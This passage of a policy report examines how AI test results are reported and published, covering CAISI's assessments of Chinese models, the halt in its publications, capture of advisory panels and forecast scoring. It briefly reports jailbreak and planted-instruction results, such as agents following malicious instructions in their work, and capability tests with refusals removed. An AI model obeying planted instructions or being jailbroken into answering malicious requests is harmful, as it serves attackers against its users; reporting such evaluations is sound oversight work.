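Testers can follow voluntary standards on which details to report. STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that houses the testing institute, issued draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in general in January 2026. An international network of government bodies has also published key practices and open questions for such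 tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The GLM-5.2 report mostly covers cyber and general capabilities, which the STREAM checklist was not written for, but its six headings fit the report well enough.

| STREAM heading | What the GLM-5.2 report contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | What each test measures | A score that would count as dangerous |
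| Test construction and grading | 41 software flaws, 285 hacking challenges and 30 malicious cyber requests | The number of biology questions |
| Version and elicitation | The exact version, how the testers ran it, and which safeguards were on | Tests with the model's built-in refusals removed |
| Model performance | A score and an error for nearly every capability test | Little |
| Human baseline | Comparisons with other AI models | Any comparison with people |
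| Interpretation | Overall judgements, and a correction of the developer's claims | A number for "probably" |

This is a good report by the standards of the field. Its most important omission is a test with the model's refusals removed, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. CAISI acknowledged this and described its misuse results as a lower bound.

Publishing sample sizes lets an outsider check the errors. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, then

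standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking challenges. The standard error is √(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points, which matches the published figure.

The same check casts doubt on the error published for ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into attacks. Each flaw has 16 "flags" for increasingly serious stages of an attack. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, with a published error of 0.9 points. For 41 × 16 = 656 independent flags, the formula gives 1.6 points. It gives 0.9 only for about three times as many flags, as if the testers had run everything three times and counted every flag separately. But flags on the same flaw are not independent, because a model that reaches a late stage has usually passed the earlier ones. The error in estimating how the model would do on other flaws is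 therefore probably larger, and could be as much as 6 points.

The main comparison still holds, since Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on the same test, but smaller gaps are less certain. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, without explaining the change. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32%. It also got further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack on a company network (17 steps against 11, on average), so ExploitBench is not the only basis for calling it the stronger of the two.

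Outsiders cannot check all of CAISI's findings. Z.ai had ranked its GLM-5.2 model between two of Anthropic's best models for coding. CAISI disagreed, based on a programming test that it built and keeps private, so readers have to take the result on trust.

A minister who reads only the summary will miss findings that appear only in the body of a report. The Kimi K3 assessment opens by saying that the model performs "significantly below" the leading ones. It reports near the end that the model completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The developer planned to let anyone download the model within days, so that single success was arguably the most important result.

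### Working compromises

A common arrangement is a public summary with a restricted annex. In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons left out caveats and dissents that were in the classified version. An AI panel could guard against this by having the same members approve both texts and by marking each public finding that the annex qualifies.

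Delaying publication works best when the danger will fade with time. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and testers who find a way around a model's safeguards could do the same. This works less well for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. The delay can be short. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The document carries the earlier date but quotes a stock-market value from the later one, so someone edited it in between. The Kimi K3 page changed on 12 August without a list of the changes. A panel that delays or revises a report should record what it changed, or readers will wonder who asked for the changes.

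Reviewers with security clearance can check evidence that is withheld from the public. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, security agencies use a classified process to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities, then ask the developers for access up to 30 days before the first outside release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes bringing in research centres that the Defense Department already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. These assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the NSA is also part of the Defense Department.

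The easiest compromise is for a panel to publish a note of what it withheld, why, who decided, and when someone will review the decision. Without such a note, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel withheld an alarming test result or nobody ran the test. Similarly, in freedom of information disputes, American courts usually require an agency to list the documents it is withholding and justify each one.

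### What American law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or a federal agency sets up or uses a group with outside members to obtain collective advice. Such a committee needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must normally announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes. The public can see its working papers and drafts, except for material that freedom-of-information law exempts from disclosure. An agency head can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a yearly summary of its work.

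The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked largely in private until June 2020, when a federal judge ruled that the Act covered it. It then held public meetings online. The Act also slows committees down. A committee with three weeks to advise on a release would use most of that time on the notice period, unless it could claim exceptional circumstances.

Many bodies escape the Act:

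- Groups made up entirely of federal employees are outside it, which exempts the testing institute.
- Committees that advise the CIA are exempt, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt others on grounds of national security.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security can exempt committees that advise the department.
- Subcommittees that report only to a parent committee can usually meet in private.
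- The National Academies, which write many scientific reports for the government, follow lighter rules and can deliberate behind closed doors.

Foreign and international panels are not covered either. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The council has to hold public meetings because it has outside members, but the staff who test the models do not have to.

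### The American center and its reports

Late in 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists CAISI's new tasks, including leading "unclassified evaluations" of national-security risks and comparing American systems with those of adversaries.

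CAISI's best-known later reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When a common jailbreak was used, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

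The AI developer Eric Hartford called the report a political attack dressed as science and pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the models. He was right about the framing, but a minister's boast does not make the measurements wrong. CAISI itself raised a more technical objection to the set-up in the GLM-5.2 report. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through their makers' services, with the makers' filters switched on for the safeguard tests. This fairly shows what a determined user can get from each, but not how the Chinese companies' own services, with whatever filters they apply, would have behaved.

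The choice of which models to evaluate is harder to defend. These reports use American models mainly for comparison, so the public learned far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models most Americans use.

### The halt in publication

In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the center test their models before release. A week later the announcement was no longer on the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

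In June, officials ordered the center to stop publishing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among those who gave the order. The halt was to last while the government implemented the executive order, and the center continued testing internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross to gain more control over testing. The story relies on unnamed sources, and no official appears to have published the instruction.

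Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted that the NSA had an important role but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out in July, so the halt was not complete. Both assessments were of Chinese models, so officials may have halted only reports on American ones, or they may have approved these two as exceptions. No further model assessments appear to have come out by the end of November.

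On 20 July the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the deletion of the testing agreements and the block on reports. He also complained that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's own AI plan had told it to study. The reports support this complaint. The DeepSeek evaluation found that the company's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on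 the subject. Khanna had to ask whether the center would test future models for propaganda at all, which he would have known if it had published a note of what it withheld. He asked for answers by 1 September, and none appears to be public.

The government has since renamed the body again. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. On 13 October a Democratic and a Republican senator urged the White House to give the center enough money and expertise to keep up with new models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*.

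### Closer to the president

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the AI industry.

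Others told AP that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress now gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and its independence has not brought it much influence. The center had apparently tested the technology only days before the government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

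The British institute provides some evidence that access helps. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than the American center has. The institute is also much larger, so access may not be the reason. It still publishes its test results, so a testing institute can be close to the head of government and keep publishing, at least where ministers tolerate unwelcome findings.

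The American arrangement is worrying mainly because it is informal. With a formal reporting line, Congress could ask who had seen a draft and what they had changed, but an informal request leaves little to ask for. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make the center harder to abolish by writing its role into law and raising its funding to $20 million. To protect the center's reports as well, Congress would need to require it to publish them and give a written reason for anything it withholds.

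The center still publishes some work. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring uplift. The guidance could improve the tests that companies and universities run and give outsiders a better basis for judging them, even though the center's own results on American models stay private.

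## Guarding against capture by industry, government or a closed circle of experts

Officials who can stop a testing institute from publishing may also be able to influence what its staff conclude. Critics call this capture, and they use the same word when companies sway a panel or when experts make decisions that belong to voters. A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

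Industry capture occurs when the companies a panel assesses skew its findings in their own favor, and government capture occurs when the government that commissioned the panel does the same. Technocratic capture occurs when experts, or the interests behind them, settle questions of value that should be decided through accountable politics.

Suppose a panel reports that a new model poses an "acceptable" risk of helping novices make viruses. One member may own shares in the developer and have persuaded the others. The minister who reappoints the members may have promised the company a quick release. Or the members may be honest and independent, but have decided among themselves how much danger the public should tolerate. The wording would be the same in each case, so nobody can detect capture from the text alone.

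### How influence reaches a panel

A panel member who works for a developer has an obvious reason to judge it leniently, but a university researcher may also depend on a company's grants or hope to work there. Oweke adds that industry funding has skewed AI research towards commercial uses and away from its effects on society. A synthesis panel could exclude everyone with company ties and still inherit this bias from the studies it reads.

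*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI often means the dominant companies. These companies can slant the evidence without lying by sharing only reassuring test results or giving early access only to testers they like. Governments have similar power over classified results.

Whoever chooses a panel's questions can shape its report without changing any of the answers. For example, a government that would rather not discuss job losses can ask only about cyberattacks. The report would then leave out job losses, even though every sentence in it may be correct.

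Capture can happen without anyone exerting pressure. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a cultural side of capture that includes "intellectual, ideological, or political forms of dominance". Experts who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers may find the same dangers obvious and the same objections silly, and they are unlikely to notice a bias they all share.

Governments can also dismiss advisers. In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, removed David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs after Nutt had publicly argued that alcohol did more harm than cannabis. Several members resigned in protest. Johnson argued that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. But the government had already rejected the council's advice on cannabis, so it did not need to remove Nutt to carry out its policy.

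The U.S. government has dismissed hundreds of outside experts since President Trump returned to office, Riddle (2026) reported for NPR in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*. A new government may reasonably want new advisers, so the total does not show how many were dismissed because of their findings. The remaining advisers will still know that they could be dismissed too.

### What policy experts say about AI companies

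*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that causes a policy to go against the public interest. Heavy lobbying for a good policy is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad policy that officials devised without industry influence.

Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees worked on AI policy in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Wei showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of his co-authors then sorted the answers independently.

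Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers take up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over the information policymakers receive in 9. The status of company leaders and influence through the media each came up in 7.

These numbers show which channels experts worry about, not how much each one changed policy. The table may have prompted some answers, and the researchers did not contact employees of general-purpose model developers, who might have disagreed. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many were concerned about how much influence companies had. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic and describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law.

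Companies can use three of the four most common channels of influence (the agenda, academics and information) without having anyone on the advisory panel, so rules about members' interests cannot close those channels.

The study also shows why people argue so much about whether capture has occurred. They must agree on what the public interest is before they can identify capture, but the interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half the interviews. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies are sincere when they accuse others of capture, since the accusations seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen now advises the president on technology.

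The direction of bias from industry capture is hard to predict. In the classic theory, established companies favour strict rules that keep out smaller rivals, but most of Wei's interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. A large developer might gain if a panel exaggerated the danger of new models, because this could lead to a costly licence that deters competitors, but it might also gain if the panel played the danger down. A minister who suspects industry influence therefore cannot correct for it by assuming that the true risk is higher than the panel states.

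### Experts as an unelected branch of government

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, gave the classic account of experts' political power in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). The title refers to unelected scientific advisers, counted as a branch of American government after the three in the constitution and the regulatory agencies. Jasanoff examined committees that advised the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, and argued that their members cannot separate science from policy in advance and instead negotiate the boundary as they work. Once they have labelled a question "scientific", people without scientific training have little say in it.

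An AI panel could present a value judgment as a technical one without meaning to. Suppose it decides that a model gives "meaningful help" only when novices' success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points. Whoever chose 5 instead of 2 also decided how much extra danger the public should accept before anyone raises an alarm.

Jasanoff did not want governments to abolish such committees. She thought they worked best when scientists and officials could negotiate the boundary between science and policy. Their aim, in her view, should be "serviceable truth", which meets scientific standards and supports a decision without sacrificing people at risk to an impossible demand for certainty. That seems a reasonable aim for AI panels too, as long as outsiders can see where the members drew the boundary.

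*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) applies a similar criticism to AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson once led the White House science office. They wrote as the British government was putting £100 million into a taskforce on AI models that later grew into the UK AI Security Institute. They called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying AI systems as part of the wider social systems in which people use them.

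Early choices about what counts as safety can reinforce themselves. A government that defines safety as preventing AI-assisted weapons will hire virologists and hackers, who will produce good studies of viruses and hacking. When a synthesis panel reviews the research, it will find far more evidence about those dangers than about, say, faulty AI decisions on welfare payments. The panel's members may conclude in good faith that weapons deserve most of the space in their report.

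Others object that the wider definition also helps a group of experts gain influence. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund calls the "purposeful confusion of terms" absurd, arguing that risks to civilisation have little in common with whether an image generator shows enough diversity. He blames people who care mainly about diversity and are good at working within bureaucracies. His account of their motives is speculation, but a panel with a wide definition must still rank its topics, and social scientists can form a closed circle as easily as computer scientists.

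### The case for letting insiders advise

Few people outside AI companies have trained a frontier model, and a panel without anyone who has might misread a test result or propose a safeguard that cannot work. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a global network of science academies, says of experts in general that the most competent often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and that the same positions can give them the knowledge a panel needs. The network therefore judges each case separately and accepts that a conflict may sometimes be "even desirable".

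Insiders are useful only if they can speak freely, and companies often bind their staff to confidentiality. A panel can also use insiders' knowledge without giving them a vote. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, can hear a person with a conflict of interest as an "expert witness", who answers questions but does not join the deliberations. An AI panel could question a developer's engineers in the same way. It would lose some of the informal knowledge that comes from drafting together, but this loss seems acceptable on questions that directly affect the engineers' employer.

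Elected officials can reject a panel's recommendations more easily than its findings. This weakens a common reply to Jasanoff, that officials remain free to refuse advice. A minister can reject a licensing scheme and defend the decision to voters, but needs other experts to challenge a finding that a model "adds little danger". If the panel leaves a subject out, the minister has no advice on it to refuse. Ministers may also welcome experts' influence, because they can blame the panel if a decision turns out badly.

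### The UN panel's members and donors

The governments that negotiated the UN panel disagreed about their own role in it, but Oweke recalls wide agreement that it needed protection from large technology companies. Four of the panel's forty members still hold their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The panel allows at most two members per employer and two per nationality, so the four must work for at least two companies, and at least two of them must be nationals of other countries. The nationality rule therefore does little to limit how many members work for American companies.

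Four people cannot outvote 36, but without a published threshold for consensus, outsiders cannot tell whether four objections would be enough to block a finding.

Candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest before their appointment, but Tucker and colleagues object that the July report contains no declarations by individual members. Readers therefore do not know which members, possibly including academics, own shares in AI companies or receive research money from them.

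The report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as the panel's donors. It does not state how much each gave, whether they gave money or services, or what conditions they attached. The amounts matter because losing a donor who covered half the costs, unlike one who covered 2%, could put the next report at risk.

Tucker and colleagues add that none of this is evidence of capture. They find it awkward that a panel warning about concentrated power relies on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. But no one can tell what a funder wants from a report just by knowing where its money came from. The Omidyar Network's money, for example, comes from the founder of eBay, and it has supported many critics of large technology companies. Tucker and colleagues disclose in their article that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that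 proposed the panel, and the site that published the article discloses funding from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures take only a few lines and help readers judge the criticism.

Tucker and colleagues also write that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of the panel's best-known members. This could be a sign of technocratic capture, or those members may have become well known because they worked on the most important problems. The panel could have made it easier to tell which by publishing its criteria for ranking topics before it drafted the report. For the next edition, the panel could also let members who work on other harms write the first ranking, and then explain any changes it makes to that ranking.

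The panel does not appear to have answered these criticisms in public by early December 2026. It said earlier that it had full discretion over the text, but that statement concerns pressure from governments and the UN, not its members' own interests.

### A president's council of technology executives

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a group of volunteers who advise the White House. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 first members and two co-chairs, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The council may have up to 24 members, but the White House does not appear to have announced any more members by early December.

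*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists each member's position. The table groups the members by their most obvious stake in a report on AI risk.

| Stake | Members |
|---|---|
| Developing AI models | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google) |
| Selling chips, computers or cloud services | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
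| Investing in technology companies | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Selling power that data centres could use | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Less direct | David Friedberg (formerly The Climate Corporation), Fred Ehrsam (co-founder of Coinbase), John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

At least eight of the council's 13 members could gain or lose a great deal from rules on frontier AI. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* puts the corporate chiefs' combined wealth at more than $900 billion. In R&D World, Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the council is rife with conflicts of interest. These conflicts may be much larger than those at the National Security Commission on AI, whose chair also had AI investments. But the members do not all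 have the same interests. A rule against publishing model weights might hurt a company that gives its models away and help one that sells access.

Earlier councils also had members from industry. FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI* reports that Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, took part in nearly an hour of public discussion before President Biden's council unanimously approved a report on AI in science in April 2024. But 19 of that council's 28 members were academic researchers, whereas Martinis is the only one on Trump's. Taylor adds that companies used to supply technical leaders such as heads of research, not chief executives. A head of research probably knows more than a chief executive about how a model behaves and has less to lose if it turns out to be dangerous.

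The council received its assignment on 15 October 2026. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed at its first meeting to commission a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and the control and accountability of models. The council has no biologist among its first 13 members, although it can take outside advice.

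The task force chose these questions, and its other decisions may also affect the answers. Its charter leaves managing risk mainly to industry, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Sacks is an outside participant in the task force and co-chairs the council, so he belongs to both the group that seeks the advice and the group that gives it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no legal authority or budget of its own and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. If the council concluded that voluntary measures were enough, its conclusion would fit the charter, the members' interests and possibly the evidence, and readers could not tell which of these had led to it. A call for binding rules would be more credible, at least if the rules did not favour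 the members' companies over smaller rivals.

Gold writes that the task force has 120 days for its work, which would end in mid-February 2027, but nobody appears to have announced a deadline for the council's report. On 8 November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted a White House statement that Trump had commissioned the report. CNA's accounts of the task force's later meetings, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* and *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, do not mention it. The second of these meetings, on 3 December, was with companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord, including Meta, Google and Nvidia, whose leaders or founders sit on the council.

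Some features of the process could limit the members' influence. Staff at a federally funded research centre, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, largely prepare the council's reports. The rule on public meetings is a weaker check, because subcommittees do most of the work and are usually exempt from it. Federal law generally bars advisers who count as part-time government employees from working on specific matters that affect their own finances. The bar does not cover the broadest policy questions, and officials can waive it if they decide that the need for an adviser's services outweighs the conflict. The White House does not appear to have published any declarations, recusals or waivers for this report.

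### What each safeguard can stop

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Public declarations (EMA) | Members hiding ties to companies | Government capture, technocratic capture |
| Disclosure before meetings (WHO) | Members bringing an undeclared interest to that meeting's subject | Government capture, technocratic capture |
| Confidential review (IPCC) | Authors with a direct stake joining unnoticed | Government capture, technocratic capture |
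| Recusal | Members deciding matters that affect their employer | Government capture, technocratic capture |
| Pooled funding | One donor attaching conditions to a report | Technocratic capture, and industry capture through members' jobs |
| Rotation | A small group staying in charge for years | Industry capture, and government capture if ministers choose the replacements |
| Opposing reviewers | Members' shared assumptions going unchallenged | Government capture, and industry capture through control of evidence |
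| Citizens' panels | Experts deciding how much risk the public should accept | Industry control of the evidence, government control of the question |

Tucker and colleagues recommend the EMA's approach, in which anyone can search members' declarations online. Journalists can then find an interest that officials overlooked. But declaring an interest does not remove it, and may even do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that disclosure worked better when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, because many then avoided it. A panel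 should therefore require declarations early enough for candidates to sell shares or give up a consultancy before they join.

Experts who advise the World Health Organization (WHO) declare their interests before meetings so that officials can exclude anyone with a conflict, but the public may not learn of those interests until much later. In 2009 the WHO declared a flu pandemic on the advice of a committee whose members' names it kept secret, partly to shield them from outside pressure. It named them more than a year later, and some had ties to drug companies. An independent review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but the secrecy had already encouraged people to suspect that they had.

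Under the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2011, last amended in 2024), candidates must fill in confidential disclosure forms before they can become authors. A committee or bureau reviews the forms and may ask a candidate to sell an investment or stay out of certain discussions. In exceptional cases, the IPCC can keep an author whose conflict cannot be resolved if that person makes a "unique contribution", but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. An AI panel could use the same exception for the few company researchers it cannot do without.

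The IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest would miss much of what matters in AI. It covers only current interests, so a researcher who left an AI company last month and kept no shares may have nothing to declare. It counts a pending job application but not the possibility of applying later, although many AI researchers could one day work for a developer. The policy also separates a conflict from a bias, which is a strongly held view from which a person does not expect to gain. Someone who is certain that AI will destroy humanity, or that it never could, has a bias. The IPCC tries to balance biases within its author teams, which works only if the people selecting the teams recognise them.

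The reviewers can be part of a closed circle too. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee consists of the organisation's own elected leaders and two legal experts, though members may not judge their own cases. The InterAcademy Partnership relies even more on insiders, because it asks each academy to check its own nominees, whom the academy knows well but also wants to see chosen.

Recusal works when a member's interest affects only part of what a panel discusses. A member from Google could leave the room while others discuss a Google model. It does not work for PCAST's report, because AI rules in general affect so many of the members' companies. If the eight members with the clearest stakes withdrew, five would remain, and two of those five run energy companies and might have to withdraw too.

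Tucker and colleagues want donors to the UN panel to pay into a common pool or a protected fund, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular chapter. This would not change who pays the members' salaries. Rotating members through fixed terms brings in new people, but a member whose term is about to end may be looking for a job in industry, and the circle of experts stays closed if outgoing members suggest their successors.

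Opposing reviewers can challenge assumptions that all the panel's members share, but whoever chooses the reviewers can bias the review. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, selected partly for their hawkish views, reassess its estimates of Soviet military power. The group, known as Team B, accused the agency's analysts of underestimating the threat, and many of its own claims later proved exaggerated. An AI panel could ask its critics to nominate reviewers, including some who think the draft is too alarmist and some who think it is too relaxed.

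Citizens' panels are suited to questions of value. In 2016 and 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion, then recommended legalising it more widely. Voters approved the necessary change to the constitution in 2018. A similar group could help decide how a government should weigh a delayed vaccine against a small reduction in the risk of an attack. But it would depend on others for the facts, and it might not choose its own subject. Ireland's parliament chose the subject for the Irish assembly.

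None of these measures stops a government from dismissing experts or a company from withholding test results. A panel's founders could give members fixed terms and require a published reason for any early removal. The UN panel's members already have some protection because the General Assembly appointed them and no single government can remove them. A panel would need a legal right to demand withheld results, or a partner that has one, such as the European AI Office. Company employees on the panel might know what the missing tests found, but without such a right their employers could still forbid them to tell the other members.

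## Checking whether the advice was accurate and whether it was used

Even a panel that has avoided capture can give wrong advice, or give accurate advice that the government ignores. An outsider can check accuracy by comparing the panel's predictions with what happened. Checking whether the advice was used is harder, because the outsider has to work out what the government would have done without it.

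### Scoring a panel's forecasts

Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts, gives each an 80% chance of coming true, and eight do. The panel is well calibrated, which means that events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

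| What the panel said | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% each time | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| 100% each time | (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |
| 50% each time | (10 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the eight that happened, 40% for the other two | (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 | 0.04 |

The panel that claimed certainty does worse than the one that said 80%, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. The panel that said 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened. The last panel does best because it identified the two doubtful events. Calibration alone does not measure this ability. A panel that says 80% ten times and is right eight times is perfectly calibrated, but a minister still cannot tell which two warnings to discount.

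Nobody can score a panel that gives no probabilities. If it calls an event "likely" and the event happens, a reader who took the word to mean 95% would give the panel a Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) of 0.0025. A reader who took it to mean 55% would give 0.2025, about 80 times worse. A forecast also needs a date and a measure that will settle it. "AI will soon help novices more" can hardly turn out false because it has neither. A panel could instead write "There is a 70% chance that a randomised trial published by the end of 2027 will find that AI significantly raises novices' completion rate", which readers could score once the date had passed.

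Even a good panel that makes ten forecasts a year would need years to show that the events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If eight out of ten such events happen, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 49% to 94%. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. If no disaster happens, a panel that put the chance at 1% has a squared error of 0.0001 and one that put it at zero has an error of 0, although the difference between the two forecasts could matter a great deal to a minister. Panels would have to show their accuracy on more frequent events, such as trial results and benchmark scores, and readers would have to assume that the skill carries over to rare ones.

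A successful warning can also look like a mistake. Suppose a panel estimates a 60% chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack within a year, and the government responds by making companies fix their weaknesses, which may prevent the attack. The panel could instead forecast what will happen without further action, but nobody can check that forecast once someone has acted. This is less of a problem for forecasts of AI capabilities, because governments rarely change those capabilities within a year.

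### Half an hour or three hours

AI assessments have so far made few claims that can be checked against outcomes. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summarised the first full International AI Safety Report for California's governor. They noted that experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view, a statement that no outcome could have contradicted. They also quoted OpenAI's expectation, from April 2025, that its models would cross its high-risk threshold for biology "in the near future". A few months later OpenAI treated two models as if they had crossed it, but only as a precaution, so it is still unclear whether the company was right.

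Findings about present capabilities are easier to check, but they go out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. In May, METR put the best model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, at 3 hours 6 minutes.

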